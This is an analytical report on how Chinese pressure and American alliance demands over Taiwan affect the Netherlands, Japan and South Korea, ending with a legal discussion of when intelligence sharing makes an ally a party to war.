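Chinese trade pressure on Australia seems to have strengthened Australia's ties with the United States. The share of Australians who trusted China to act responsibly fell from 52% in 2018 to 16% in 2021, according to the Lowy Institute's polls, and Australia joined AUKUS that September. China's military build-up would also have pushed Australia toward the United States, so the trade measures were not the only cause. Australia's partners did not share its losses, and American, Canadian and New Zealand exporters took over some of the sales that Australians had lost in China.

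The EU brought a complaint at the World Trade Organization over Lithuania's treatment but let it lapse in January 2025. Taiwan offered investment and loans. The strongest demands for a compromise came from foreign companies that had no say over the office's name but might have to close their plants because of it. The Nexperia ban similarly hurt carmakers in Germany, Japan and North America, who wanted the chips back whether or not the Dutch order stood. Retaliation seems most likely to divide a coalition when it harms members that had no part in the original decision.

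American pressure has so far united Europeans against Washington. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. Germany has its own interest because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Backing the Dutch has required little of these governments, however, since Congress has not yet passed the bill and no government has had to retaliate.

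### Is this entrapment?

The research on entrapment deals with wars, and nobody has attacked the Netherlands. Economic harm is also easier to escape than a war. A government can change an export rule and wait for trade to recover, but it cannot easily withdraw once its soldiers are fighting.

The cases also differ in how the Dutch became involved. The 2019 decision comes closest to entrapment. The Dutch had some worries of their own about Chinese access to the technology, but they had been willing to license the sale until the United States, an ally they depend on for defence, objected. With Nexperia, they had enough reasons to act that they might have done so without American pressure. The MATCH Act would be economic coercion by an ally rather than entrapment, because it relies on American control over the parts in ASML's machines and not on any Dutch promise. Washington could treat a country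 outside NATO the same way.

Beijing may care little about these distinctions, but who signs the rule could matter to the Dutch. If they adopt the American controls within the deadline, they will keep the power to issue licences, and China can hold them responsible for every refusal. If they refuse, ASML will probably have to obey Washington anyway, but the government could tell Beijing that it had objected. *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) suggests that it plans to object in Washington and ask for an exemption. Its objection might spare other Dutch exporters, but it would not protect ASML, whose Chinese customers could sue for withheld repairs under the law that Wingtech has used against Nexperia.

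## Japan after its prime minister's statement on Taiwan

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could give Japan legal grounds to fight. China retaliated with travel warnings and export controls, and relations had not recovered a year later. Japan has more at stake than the Netherlands, because a war over Taiwan could lead to Chinese missile strikes on its territory as well as lost trade.

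### American bases and prior consultation

Japan's westernmost island, Yonaguni, is about 110 km from Taiwan. The United States keeps about 55,000 troops in Japan, including Marines on Okinawa and the Seventh Fleet at Yokosuka. Article 6 of the 1960 security treaty lets US forces use Japanese bases for the security of the "Far East" as well as of Japan. RIPS (2025), a Tokyo research institute, points out that this covers the defence of South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines. If China struck these bases, it would be attacking Japanese territory, and Japan could fight back in ordinary self-defence.

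In 1954 Washington obtained a written veto over Chiang Kai-shek's use of force. Six years later Tokyo obtained a weaker check on Washington. In *Exchanged Notes, Regarding the Implementation of Article VI*, Japan's prime minister and the American secretary of state (Kishi and Herter, 1960) agreed that the United States would consult Tokyo before making major changes to its forces or their equipment in Japan, and before using bases there for combat operations other than the defence of Japan. The notes do not require Tokyo's consent, though Eisenhower told Kishi that he did not intend to act against Japan's wishes.

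The two governments have never held a formal consultation. During the Vietnam War, Tokyo avoided the need for one by treating American units that left for Vietnam as transfers. According to a document published by the National Security Archive, the two sides arranged in 1960 for American forces to fight from Japan immediately if UN forces in Korea came under attack. That exception did not cover Taiwan.

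In RAND's *Death by Nemawashi* (2025), Jeffrey Hornung warns that *nemawashi*, the Japanese practice of winning everyone's agreement before making a decision, could take too long. A prime minister would want the support of civil servants, the ruling parties, the armed forces and probably the local politicians whose districts host bases. Agreeing to help could bring Chinese attacks on Japanese cities, while failing to decide could end the alliance or let China win. Hornung wants the allies to settle in peacetime what help Japan would give and when. This would save time but make it harder for Japan to stay out of a war.

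### The bases in the CSIS wargame

In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham of CSIS played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion in most of the games, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, and Japan lost more than 100 combat aircraft and 26 warships. Chinese missiles destroyed most of the allied aircraft on the ground.

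The three researchers called Japan the "linchpin" because American fighter aircraft could not take part effectively without bases there. They assumed by default that Japan would let the Americans fight from its bases but would join in only if China attacked its territory. In one game, Japan stayed neutral and refused the use of the bases, and China won. That game included other assumptions that favoured China, so the defeat cannot be attributed to Japan's neutrality alone. A wargame cannot give the probability of a real outcome, but this one shows why the bases matter to both sides. They give the United States a good chance of defending Taiwan and China a reason to attack Japan.

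### The "survival-threatening situation"

Until 2014, Japanese governments held that the constitution allowed force only if Japan itself came under attack. In July of that year the cabinet adopted a new interpretation that permitted limited collective self-defence, meaning force to help another country that has been attacked. Parliament put it into effect with a security law in September 2015. Critics said at the time that the law could entangle Japan in American-led conflicts, according to The Japan Times (2015). The full test, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan's Security Policy* (2026), has three conditions:

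1. Someone has attacked Japan, or has attacked a foreign country in a close relationship with Japan. In the second case, the attack must also threaten Japan's survival and pose a clear danger of overturning its people's right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness.
2. Japan has no other appropriate means of repelling the attack, ensuring its survival and protecting its people.
3. Japan uses only the minimum force necessary.

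An attack on another country that meets the first condition creates a "survival-threatening situation". In a lesser category, for events with an "important influence" on Japan's security, Japanese forces can supply US forces but not fight beside them. The cabinet decides which category applies. Parliament must normally approve the use of force beforehand, but in an emergency it can give approval afterwards.

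*Enhancing US-Japan Allied Deterrence Across the Taiwan Strait* (Matsuda, 2025) notes that the law's wording leaves much to the judgment of the government of the day. No government has yet declared a survival-threatening situation. Japan has used other powers in the law more freely, and its forces had carried out 140 armed escort missions for the United States by the end of 2024, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Marks 10 Years since Landmark Security Legislation Took Effect*.

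### What Takaichi said

Katsuya Okada, an opposition politician and former foreign minister, asked Takaichi when a crisis over Taiwan would meet this test. She replied that a line of civilian ships around the island would not meet it. She said that if China blockaded Taiwan with warships, American forces came to help and fighting broke out, this "can become a survival-threatening situation, no matter how you look at it" (Adnkronos' *Japan's Takaichi Draws Ire of China over Taiwan* (2025)).

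In this scenario, China's attack on American forces would trigger the law. Takaichi did not promise to defend Taiwan, and her example gave Japan no reason to fight if the United States stayed out. Some English reports quoted her as saying that a blockade "would" be a survival-threatening situation, but the Japanese phrase is closer to "could become". *A Parallel World Amid Diplomatic Stalemate* (Kawashima, 2026) criticises the Japanese government for not publishing an official English translation.

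Other Japanese politicians had said similar things before Takaichi. In 2021 Taro Aso, then deputy prime minister, said that Japan would have to defend Taiwan alongside the United States, and the former prime minister Shinzo Abe called a Taiwan emergency an emergency for Japan. But prime ministers in office had kept to general statements about peace in the Taiwan Strait. Takaichi was the first to describe a specific case that could justify force under the 2015 law, according to Malay Mail (2025). GMF's *Japan's Takaichi Stands Firm on Taiwan* calls her remarks neither new nor surprising, while American intelligence agencies saw a "significant shift". Both views are defensible, since the idea was old but no sitting prime minister had endorsed it so specifically.

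Three days later Takaichi refused to withdraw the remark but said she should avoid talking about specific scenarios, according to Asia News Network's *Japan PM Takaichi reflects on Taiwan comments* (2025). The foreign ministry now quotes only her statement from that day that the government would judge each case on its facts. The government has therefore returned to its earlier ambiguity without saying she was wrong.

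### China's measures and their cost

| Date | What China did | Effect by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | Advised its citizens not to travel to Japan | Chinese visitors fell by half in January–September |
| 19 November 2025 | Stopped buying Japanese seafood again | Small, because sales had barely resumed after a ban in 2023 |
| 6 January 2026 | Banned exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) that could strengthen Japan's military | Exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell by 98% in January–September |
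| By early March 2026 | Put 20 Japanese companies and universities on an export blacklist | Those on the list lost access to Chinese dual-use goods |

The travel advice did much less harm than forecast. In November 2025 the Nomura Research Institute estimated that a boycott could cost Japan about ¥2.2 trillion a year. In the first nine months of 2026, the total number of foreign visitors fell by only 2.9%, or about 0.9 million, according to the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia (2026). The number of Chinese visitors fell by some 3.7 million, from about 7.5 million in the same months of 2025, but growth from other countries made up roughly three-quarters of that loss. Businesses that relied on Chinese customers still suffered. The clothing company Goldwin, for example, lost 20–30% of its revenue from Chinese tourists.

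The export controls could be more serious. CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* notes that Japan still bought 63% of its imported rare earth metals from China in 2024, after more than a decade of trying to reduce its dependence. Geopolitechs' *China Plans to Reimpose Rare Earth Export Controls on Japan* cites a Nomura estimate that three months of rare earth restrictions would cost Japan about ¥660 billion, and a year would cost ¥2.6 trillion, or 0.43% of GDP.

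Johnson and Yoshida (2026), in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations*, report that China exported 18 tons of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tons a year earlier. Shipments of dysprosium and terbium oxide, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets, also nearly stopped. The drop in yttrium oxide also hurts chipmaking, because manufacturers coat the inside of etching machines with it. These figures measure how much China withheld rather than how much production Japan lost, so they are harder to compare with Nomura's forecast. Stockpiles and other suppliers may have reduced the losses.

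The ban also threatens companies outside Japan, because China says it will hold any organisation in any country liable for passing restricted Chinese goods to Japan. An American or Dutch company that passed on such goods could therefore face Chinese penalties because of a Japanese statement that the company's own government had no part in. CSIS also sees a change of purpose, since China had mostly used mineral controls in trade disputes and has now tied them to Taiwan.

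Most Japanese companies have not left China. An October survey by PwC Japan found that 49% planned to keep their existing operations there, up from 39% a year earlier. China also still needs Japanese technology. A Chinese brokerage concluded in October that the country's chip industry was far from being able to manage without Japan, according to *Japan, China Shifting to Selective Economic Dependence* (2026). This may be one reason Beijing has not cut off more trade.

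China also applied military pressure. In December 2025, its fighters locked their radar onto Japanese aircraft near Okinawa, which a pilot can take as a sign of imminent attack. Such activity would outlast any trade measure if it became routine. Kawashima worries that China will use the dispute to make it routine, as it did with patrols around the disputed Senkaku Islands after a quarrel in 2012.

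Takaichi has not made the retraction Beijing demanded. Her party won its biggest victory ever in a snap election in February 2026. In Takahara and Ren's *How dangerous is the current China-Japan rift?*, a debate between a Japanese and a Chinese scholar, Akio Takahara argues that anger at China's measures helped her. At a summit in Shenzhen that November, Xi shook Takaichi's hand but held no formal talks with her, according to Ganglani's *Why Xi's brief APEC handshake with Takaichi reflects a frozen China-Japan relationship* (2026).

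### Washington's response

Trump gave Takaichi little public support. Japanese diplomats asked for it, but he told his officials to stay quiet because he wanted to protect his trade deal with Xi, according to Fulcrum, a Singapore-based analysis site. In late November 2025 he spoke to Xi and, a few hours later, to Takaichi. He reportedly told her to "lower the volume" on Taiwan (ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026)), though Tokyo denied that he had advised her to soften her position. The State Department did criticise China over the radar incident, and American bombers flew with Japanese fighters that December.

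Japan's government seems to have feared abandonment more than entrapment. In a later television appearance, Takaichi warned that the alliance could collapse if Japan stood by while American forces were under attack, according to Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site. Snyder's theory predicts this fear in a state that depends heavily on its ally. The remark was partly meant to show Washington that Japan would do its share, so Trump's silence hurt. The silence also mattered because a Japanese promise to fight beside the Americans deters China only if Beijing expects the Americans to fight.

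RAND's *Japan Should Help Sink China's Invasion Fleet* (2026) proposes that Tokyo privately tell Washington it is ready to strike a Chinese invasion force. It acknowledges that Japan could not consider this without private assurances from the United States that it would defend Taiwan. Trump's dealings with Xi since then have made such assurances harder to rely on.

### Public opinion and Okinawa

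The Japanese public is more worried about being drawn in. In a Kyodo News poll in mid-November 2025, 48.8% supported using collective self-defence in a Taiwan crisis and 44.2% opposed it. In a 2023 Asahi Shimbun poll on a more concrete scenario, a military conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, about 80% worried that Japan would be drawn in. Only 11% wanted Japanese forces to fight alongside the Americans, while 56% wanted to limit them to rear support. Support for military action may have grown since 2023, but people probably also find it easier to approve of a legal right than of actual fighting.

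National polls include very few Okinawans, the people most exposed. Okinawa has about 70% of the land that American forces use exclusively in Japan but only about 1% of the population, so a national sample of 1,000 would include roughly a dozen Okinawans. In a 2019 referendum there, 72% of voters opposed building a new American base at Henoko, on a turnout of 52%. The vote was about that base, not Taiwan, and some Okinawans who opposed it may still support the alliance. But the result suggests that a prime minister who sought local agreement in a crisis could meet strong resistance.

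### Deterrence or escalation?

Japan is revising its three main security documents and aims to finish by the end of 2026. Johnson and Yoshida expect them to include a considerable rise in defence spending and to name China as a top strategic concern. *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy* (The Star, 2026) reports that the new strategy would also promote "collective resilience" to reduce Japan's reliance on China for minerals, energy and food, and that analysts fear escalation. Rumi Aoyama of Waseda University thinks China has kept up its pressure partly to restrain these plans.

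Japanese officials argue that the 2015 law and closer ties with the United States strengthen deterrence. Matsuda similarly argues that China could be less confident of a quick victory over Taiwan now that Japan has put missiles on its south-western islands and set up a joint command that can work more closely with American forces. In RUSI's *Japan's Stance on Taiwan's Security is Good for the Status Quo*, Philip Shetler-Jones thinks Takaichi's remark could also deter an attack. He fears that overconfident Chinese leaders might otherwise attack because they expect Taiwan's friends to stand aside.

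Okada says that the remark "could become a path leading to war", according to Jiji Press' *CDP's Okada Says PM's Taiwan Remark Could Be Path Leading to War* (2025). A simple model shows how both he and Shetler-Jones could be right. Let B be the military value to China of a surprise strike on the bases in Japan, L the cost of having Japan as an enemy, and q the chance that Japan would join the war even if China left it alone. Sparing the bases costs China qL on average, while striking them costs L − B. China therefore does better to strike when

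B > (1 − q)L

As an illustration, suppose that B is 4 and L is 10. If q is 0.5, China loses 5 by sparing the bases and 6 by striking them, so it spares them. If a firmer Japanese commitment raises q to 0.8, China loses 8 by sparing them, so it strikes instead. Japan now adds 6 to China's losses in a war instead of 5, which gives China slightly less reason to start one. But if war came anyway, it would begin with a Chinese attack on Japan. A strike on the bases would also be a strike on the United States, however, which might matter more to Beijing than Japan's reaction.

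Takaichi probably did not raise q much. The bases already gave Chinese planners good reason to expect Japanese involvement. She did not change the law, and Japan would still have to decide at the time whether to get involved. The two scholars who debated the dispute disagree about how Beijing understood her statement. Takahara suspects that officials told Xi only the most provocative line. His Chinese counterpart, Ren Xiao, says Beijing fully understood that she meant Japanese military involvement. If Ren is right, China understood the signal, but its furious response does not show that it became more cautious.

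Beijing may also have learned from her answer what it could do without triggering the law. Matsuda describes a "quarantine", in which the Chinese coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan without a formal blockade. Takaichi had said that civilian ships surrounding the island would not create a survival-threatening situation, and coast guard ships fall between civilian ships and warships. Stronger deterrence against an invasion could make such methods more attractive to China.

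So far the statement has left Japan more exposed. Japan has visibly lost supplies and diplomatic channels and come under military pressure, but nobody can observe whether the remark has made an attack on Taiwan less likely. The travel boycott did less damage than forecast, while the full cost of the export controls is still unclear. Those controls have also given Japan a stronger reason to find other suppliers. Even if Takaichi had said nothing, China might have cited Japan's new defence plans to justify some of the same measures. A clear American promise to defend Taiwan would make her warning more credible, but also make Japan more certain to enter the war if deterrence failed.

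## South Korea and the use of American forces over Taiwan

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has avoided being as specific about Taiwan as Takaichi was. But the United States keeps 28,500 troops in his country to deter North Korea, and it increasingly wants them to help deter China too. The two allies have argued for two decades about "strategic flexibility", the freedom to use these troops elsewhere. South Korea's chipmakers, Samsung and SK hynix, face a related problem because their factories in China depend on American permission.

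### The 2006 joint statement

The issue became prominent in 2004, when Washington sent about 3,600 of its troops from South Korea to Iraq. In March 2005 President Roh Moo-hyun promised that his country would never become involved in a conflict in Northeast Asia without its consent. In January 2006 the two governments issued a compromise, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *United States and the Republic of Korea Launch Strategic Consultation* (2006). South Korea (the ROK) "respects the necessity for strategic flexibility of the U.S. forces in the ROK". In return, the United States respects South Korea's position that it "shall not be involved in a regional conflict in Northeast Asia against ...".

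South Korea's foreign ministry presented the second part as a condition on the first. Lee Chul-kee (2006), in *Strategic Flexibility of U.S. Forces in Korea*, objected that it kept South Korea out of a regional war but not the American forces based there. He argued that if those forces fought China from Korean bases, South Korea would be in the confrontation even if its own soldiers stayed at home. Lee, a professor in Seoul, wanted to replace the alliance with a regional security system, but his reading of the text is sound. The Americans gave up little by signing it. According to Chun, in *Unspoken Truth About Strategic Flexibility*, Washington has always held that it may redeploy its forces from anywhere.

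*Seoul's Dilemma in the Face of a New Sole Pacing Threat* (Work, 2025) draws on 42 interviews with officials and experts in South Korea and the United States and concludes that the two governments "agreed to disagree". The statement does not specify who would judge the will of the Korean people, or when. Japan's 1960 notes at least oblige Washington to consult Tokyo before using bases in Japan for combat elsewhere.

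### Summit language and American commanders

In August 2025 President Lee said flexibility was "not an issue we can easily agree with", according to the Lokmat Times. But his national security adviser reported "broad agreement on direction" after talks with the Americans that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The August 2025 U.S.-South Korea Summit*.

That November the two governments issued another text that each could interpret differently. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), they promised to strengthen American deterrence against "all regional threats to the Alliance", which could include China. They also affirmed "relevant understandings since 2006". Wi Seong-rak, Lee's national security adviser, takes the latter phrase to mean that Washington must respect South Korea's concerns when it uses American forces. He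 said in May 2026 that neither government could act alone, according to Asia Business Daily's *"OPCON Transfer" Wi Seongrak* (2026).

American commanders have been less guarded. In November 2025 General Xavier Brunson, who leads US Forces Korea, published *The East-Up Map*, an essay about a map turned so that east is at the top. He notes that his headquarters is about 612 miles from Beijing and argues that forces in Korea could "impose costs" on China's Northern Fleet. In October 2026 Joseph Hilbert, the commander of the US Eighth Army, said it would be "irresponsible" for his troops to focus only on the peninsula, according to the Lowy Institute's *OPCON*.

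Several of the people Work interviewed thought the American forces now in Korea were poorly suited to a war over Taiwan, because their main role is to support a ground war against North Korea. But American intelligence aircraft from Korea have operated around Taiwan in recent years. Brunson also wants a Multi-Domain Task Force in Korea, an army unit with cyber, electronic warfare and space capabilities that could detect threats across the region. Bahk (2026) reports in *Allies train for possible Chinese, Russian intervention in Korean Peninsula conflict* that Washington has not decided whether to station one there.

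### The Yellow Sea flights and the missile defences

On 18 and 19 February 2026, American fighters from Osan Air Base flew more than 100 sorties over the Yellow Sea, which Koreans call the West Sea. Some of the fighters reportedly entered the area between the South Korean and Chinese air defence identification zones. Each country asks foreign aircraft to identify themselves inside its zone. China sent up its own fighters, and a brief standoff followed.

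South Korea's defence minister telephoned Brunson to protest that the Americans had not shared enough about the exercise beforehand. The Americans then ended it early, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US give conflicting accounts of West Sea drill communication* (2026). Brunson's command said that it had notified the South Koreans but regretted that the minister had not heard in time. The two accounts could both be true, since Asia Business Daily's *Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-baek Protests to USFK Commander* reports that the Americans gave notice of the training but did not explain its purpose or flight plans. Seoul could influence the operation once it had begun but had no chance to prevent the standoff.

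A month later the Americans began moving air defence equipment from South Korea to the Middle East for the war with Iran. *The Path Forward for Alliance Modernization and Redesigning the U.S.-South Korea Alliance* (Seol, 2026) cites American press reports that the equipment included parts of a THAAD missile-defence system. President Lee told his cabinet that Seoul had objected but that "we cannot fully push through our position". In May, Wi denied that any major equipment had left, though he conceded that some parts and supplies might have. The two men may have meant different things by major equipment, but Lee's statement deserves more weight because a president has little reason to exaggerate his weakness.

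### Why Seoul fears both dangers

| What American forces in Korea do in a war over Taiwan | Danger from China | Danger from North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and take no part | Low, unless China expects them to join later | Little change |
| Fight from Korean bases | Missile strikes on the bases, and economic retaliation | Pyongyang may act while the Americans are busy |
| Leave to fight from elsewhere | Lower, but China may still blame Seoul for letting them go | Pyongyang may see weaker defences |

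South Korea has strong forces of its own but relies on the United States for nuclear deterrence and much of its intelligence and missile defence. A war over Taiwan could bring entrapment and abandonment at once, because Washington could use its bases in South Korea against China and also withdraw the forces that protect the country. This makes it hard for Seoul to trade one risk off against the other, as Snyder describes.

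American policy in 2026 has strengthened the fear of abandonment. The January defence strategy gave South Korea primary responsibility for deterring North Korea, with "critical but more limited" American support. In August Trump ordered the military to scale down a regular joint exercise, according to The Korea Times (2026).

In a war, an American general would command the combined American and South Korean forces. Lee wants South Korea to take over this command, known as wartime operational control. The transfer would give Seoul more authority over the defence of the peninsula but, as the Lowy Institute notes, no say over American forces acting separately. It might even free more American forces to leave the peninsula.

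Conversely, a war in Korea could draw in China. In December 2026 Brunson described a joint team that considers how to keep China and Russia out of a war on the peninsula. The team has operated only during exercises since 2025. Kim Yeoul-soo, a South Korean defence analyst, thinks that agreeing on a response in advance would strengthen deterrence, according to *Why China figures more prominently in US military planning for Korean Peninsula* (Bahk, 2026).

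### Korean public opinion

In August 2022 the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo and the East Asia Institute, a Seoul think tank, asked what South Korea's military should do if a conflict broke out over Taiwan. About 42% wanted to limit it to rear support for American forces, 22.5% wanted it to join American operations, and 18% opposed any involvement. Nearly two-thirds therefore accepted some role, but most did not choose combat. The options concerned South Korean forces, so the poll did not measure public support for American aircraft attacking Chinese ships from Osan.

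Fear of abandonment shows more clearly in polls on nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Asan Institute, another Seoul think tank, found that 76% of respondents supported South Korea developing its own nuclear weapons. Such questions usually don't mention the consequences, and support falls when pollsters mention sanctions or damage to the alliance.

### Korean chip factories in China

Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers, in the Chinese city of Xi'an. SK hynix makes about 40% of its DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi, and some of its flash memory in Dalian. Samsung has roughly a third of the world market for flash memory and SK hynix has roughly a third of the market for DRAM, so Xi'an supplies roughly an eighth of the world's flash memory and Wuxi supplies a similar share of the world's DRAM.

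These plants need American equipment and parts. When Washington restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, it gave the Korean companies a one-year exemption. In 2023 it made them "validated end-users", which let their Chinese plants receive approved equipment indefinitely without separate licences. On 29 August 2025, four days after Lee met Trump in Washington, the Commerce Department announced it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It planned to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. In December it instead approved shipments to the plants for 2026.

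The companies avoided an immediate shutdown, but they lost their open-ended permission and now have to plan decades of factory operation around one-year approvals. Seoul also has to consider these approvals when it disagrees with Washington about other issues, including the use of American troops.

The MATCH Act could make the position worse, because its ban on tools and servicing would cover the Korean plants unless Congress kept the House version's exemption for foreign-owned factories. Without that exemption, the plants could fall behind within a few years, because memory makers must keep adopting new production methods to compete on cost. A complete ban on servicing would harm them much sooner. Buyers elsewhere would probably pay more for memory, and the Chinese manufacturers CXMT and YMTC could win customers from the Koreans.

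If Seoul took a harder line, Beijing could obstruct the plants with inspections or lawsuits, though China would then lose memory chips that its electronics companies need. In a war over Taiwan, the owners might lose control of the plants altogether.

### China's retaliation over THAAD

South Korea's decision to host an American missile defence system damaged its relations with China in 2016 and 2017. In July 2016 Washington and Seoul announced that they would station a THAAD battery in the south-east of South Korea to shoot down North Korean missiles. Beijing objected mainly to the radar, which it said could see far into China and weaken its nuclear deterrent. Washington and Seoul replied that the system was aimed only at North Korea.

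China never formally announced sanctions, but Korean singers and actors began losing Chinese engagements in 2016. In February 2017 the Korean retail group Lotte agreed to give up a golf course for the American THAAD missile defense battery, and Chinese inspectors soon closed most of its supermarkets in China, usually citing fire safety. At one point 87 of its 99 large stores were shut. In March Chinese officials told travel agencies to stop selling group tours to South Korea.

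The number of Chinese visitors fell from 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. Hyundai's car sales in China fell by about 31%, though it was already losing customers to cheaper Chinese brands. Lotte sold its Chinese supermarkets in 2018. The Hyundai Research Institute, a private think tank, estimated in 2017 that the dispute could cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won (about $7.5 billion) that year, or 0.5% of GDP. But South Korean exports to China rose by about 14% in 2017, largely because China kept buying memory chips.

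Washington gave Seoul little help with these costs. In April 2017 Trump even said that South Korea should pay $1 billion for the battery.

The dispute eased after Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017. On 30 October his foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told parliament that South Korea was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile-defence network, and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. These positions became known as the "three noes". The next day Seoul and Beijing announced that they would restore normal relations.

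Seoul called the three noes a description of existing policy, while Beijing treated them as commitments. In 2022 China said Seoul had also agreed to limit the use of the existing battery, which President Yoon Suk-yeol's government denied. China kept some restrictions on group tours until August 2023. It did not get the battery removed, but it may have discouraged further deployments. Yoon promised in his 2022 campaign to buy another THAAD system but did not, though cost and local opposition could also explain this.

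### The sanctions on Hanwha

On 14 October 2025 China barred its companies and citizens from doing business with five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder. One of them runs a shipyard in Philadelphia that Hanwha had bought the year before. Beijing said the subsidiaries had helped an American investigation into China's shipbuilding industry, which had led Washington to charge Chinese ships port fees.

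The sanctions seem to have done little direct damage, but they threatened a policy that was very important to Seoul, which had promised to invest $150 billion in American shipbuilding as part of a trade deal that lowered American tariffs. China was punishing a Korean company over its work in the United States, even though Seoul had made no new commitment on Taiwan.

Trump and Xi settled the matter in the same deal that eased the Nexperia dispute. Washington suspended the port fees and Beijing suspended the sanctions, both for one year. Seoul's relief therefore depended on both governments keeping the agreement.

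### What Seoul and Tokyo have gained

*The Defense Post* noted in February 2026 that Lee had stayed out of the dispute between China and Japan. His government has endorsed peace in the Taiwan Strait and opposed "unilateral changes to the status quo", but it has not described a case in which South Korea would fight. Xi made a state visit to South Korea in November 2025, and Lee visited Beijing in January 2026. By contrast, Japan was still under Chinese export controls in late 2026.

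Seoul's caution probably helped it avoid similar penalties, but Beijing also had reason to treat it well while trying to isolate Tokyo. This treatment might not last if American forces in Korea took on a larger role. Lee Dong-gyu of the Asan Institute told Bahk that China might then put economic pressure on Seoul, though he expected it to be less sweeping than the pressure on Japan.

Neither approach has secured a dependable American commitment. Takaichi's firmer line won her little public support from Trump. Lee offered investment and higher defence spending and received American approval to build nuclear-powered submarines. But the head of the US Navy said it was a "natural expectation" that the submarines would help to deter China, according to The Washington Times (2025). The submarines could therefore increase the pressure on Seoul to take part.

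Japan may have gained some deterrence by being more explicit, while South Korea has kept better relations with Beijing, whose help Lee also wants in restarting talks with North Korea. But in a crisis, Seoul could not stay vague for long if the Americans wanted to fly combat missions from Osan. Some of Work's interviewees want the allies to discuss such cases in detail beforehand, and one South Korean proposed adding specific measures to the 2006 understanding. That could prevent another surprise like the February flights, but Seoul would have to decide in peacetime which operations it could accept, and China might retaliate if it learned what Seoul had decided.

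## When sharing intelligence and targeting data makes an ally a party to war

American jets taking off from Osan would visibly involve South Korea in a war, but an ally can also involve itself by sending the United States the position of a Chinese ship. International lawyers generally agree that sharing broad intelligence does not make the sender a party to the war, and many think that sharing coordinates for a particular strike can. But the law has been a poor guide to which countries an enemy attacks. Russia has not openly attacked the NATO states that helped Ukraine find targets, while in 2026 Iran struck its Gulf neighbours, including some that had promised not to let anyone attack Iran from their territory.

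### Neutrality, complicity and party status

Under the traditional law of neutrality, codified in the Hague Conventions of 1907, a country that stays out of a war must not help either side, including by sending it military intelligence. Some lawyers accept a looser "qualified neutrality", which lets a country favour the victim of aggression. Coventry examines both versions in a thesis on intelligence sharing.

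A breach of neutrality does not by itself make a country a party to the war. Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024) point out in *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law* that neutrality law was meant to contain wars, and that it would spread them if every breach brought in another country. Kuwait reportedly let Iraqi combat aircraft use its airspace during the Iran–Iraq war, but only Iran treated Kuwait as a party.

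A country can also be responsible for helping another to break the law. Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility applies when a state knowingly aids an act that would be wrongful for both states. The helper is responsible only for its own assistance. Governments and scholars disagree about whether it must also intend the wrongful act. Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, argues that deliberately avoiding the truth can be enough to make the helper responsible. He thinks the standard is lower for serious violations of the laws of war, where knowingly taking a risk may be enough.

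A co-party is a state whose support to a belligerent makes it a party to the armed conflict. This status depends on the facts, so a government cannot avoid it by denying that it is at war. Under the laws of war, the enemy may target a co-party's soldiers and military equipment. But co-party status does not give the enemy a right to start attacking that state, as the Lieber Institute's *Joining in Wars* (2024) explains. A state that helps the victim of an armed attack is acting in collective self-defence, and the aggressor has no right of self-defence against it.

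### The scholars' tests and five kinds of help

No treaty defines when support for a country at war makes a state a party to that war. Wentker and colleagues propose that a state becomes a party when its contribution is directly connected to hostilities, meaning acts that harm the enemy, and it coordinates with its partner in those acts, knowing how the partner uses its help. In *At War?* (2022), Wentker had proposed a stricter version, which required coordination close enough to involve the state in decisions about the operations.

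Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy, proposes four factors for deciding whether a state's support makes it a party to a war in the Lieber Institute's *Are We at War?* (2022): whether the state intends to contribute to specific operations, how much those operations benefit, how integral its help is to them, and how soon the partner uses it. He gives more weight to intent. If American officers identified a ship for Ukraine without meaning to help sink it, he would not count that as joining the war.

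Milanovic's article concerns complicity, so the last column below covers a separate question from party status. According to Opinio Juris' *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine* (2022), he and Schmitt both distinguish between types of intelligence when discussing party status. The two rows on automated systems are inferences from the tests.

| What the ally supplies | A party, for Wentker and colleagues? | A party, for Schmitt? | Responsible if the strike is unlawful, for Milanovic? |
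|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence, such as the enemy's overall strength | No | No | Unlikely, because the ally would not know about the strike |
| Warning of an attack | Yes, if it helps to disrupt a specific operation | Yes, if it lets the partner quickly avoid a specific strike | Rarely, because escaping an attack is lawful |
| Coordinates for a named target | Probably, if the ally knows their use | Yes, if the ally means to assist the attack | Yes, if the ally knew the strike was unlawful or avoided finding out |
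| A target list ranked by an AI system | Probably, if strikes follow directly from it | Depends on intent and on how soon the partner uses it | Harder to establish, because the ally may not know which strikes will follow |
| Operating the system that selects and directs the strike | Yes | Yes | The ally may have committed the wrong itself |

The second row may surprise governments that think of warnings as purely defensive. A general warning that an invasion is coming would not make an ally a party to the war, but telling a partner to move an air-defence battery before a missile lands could.

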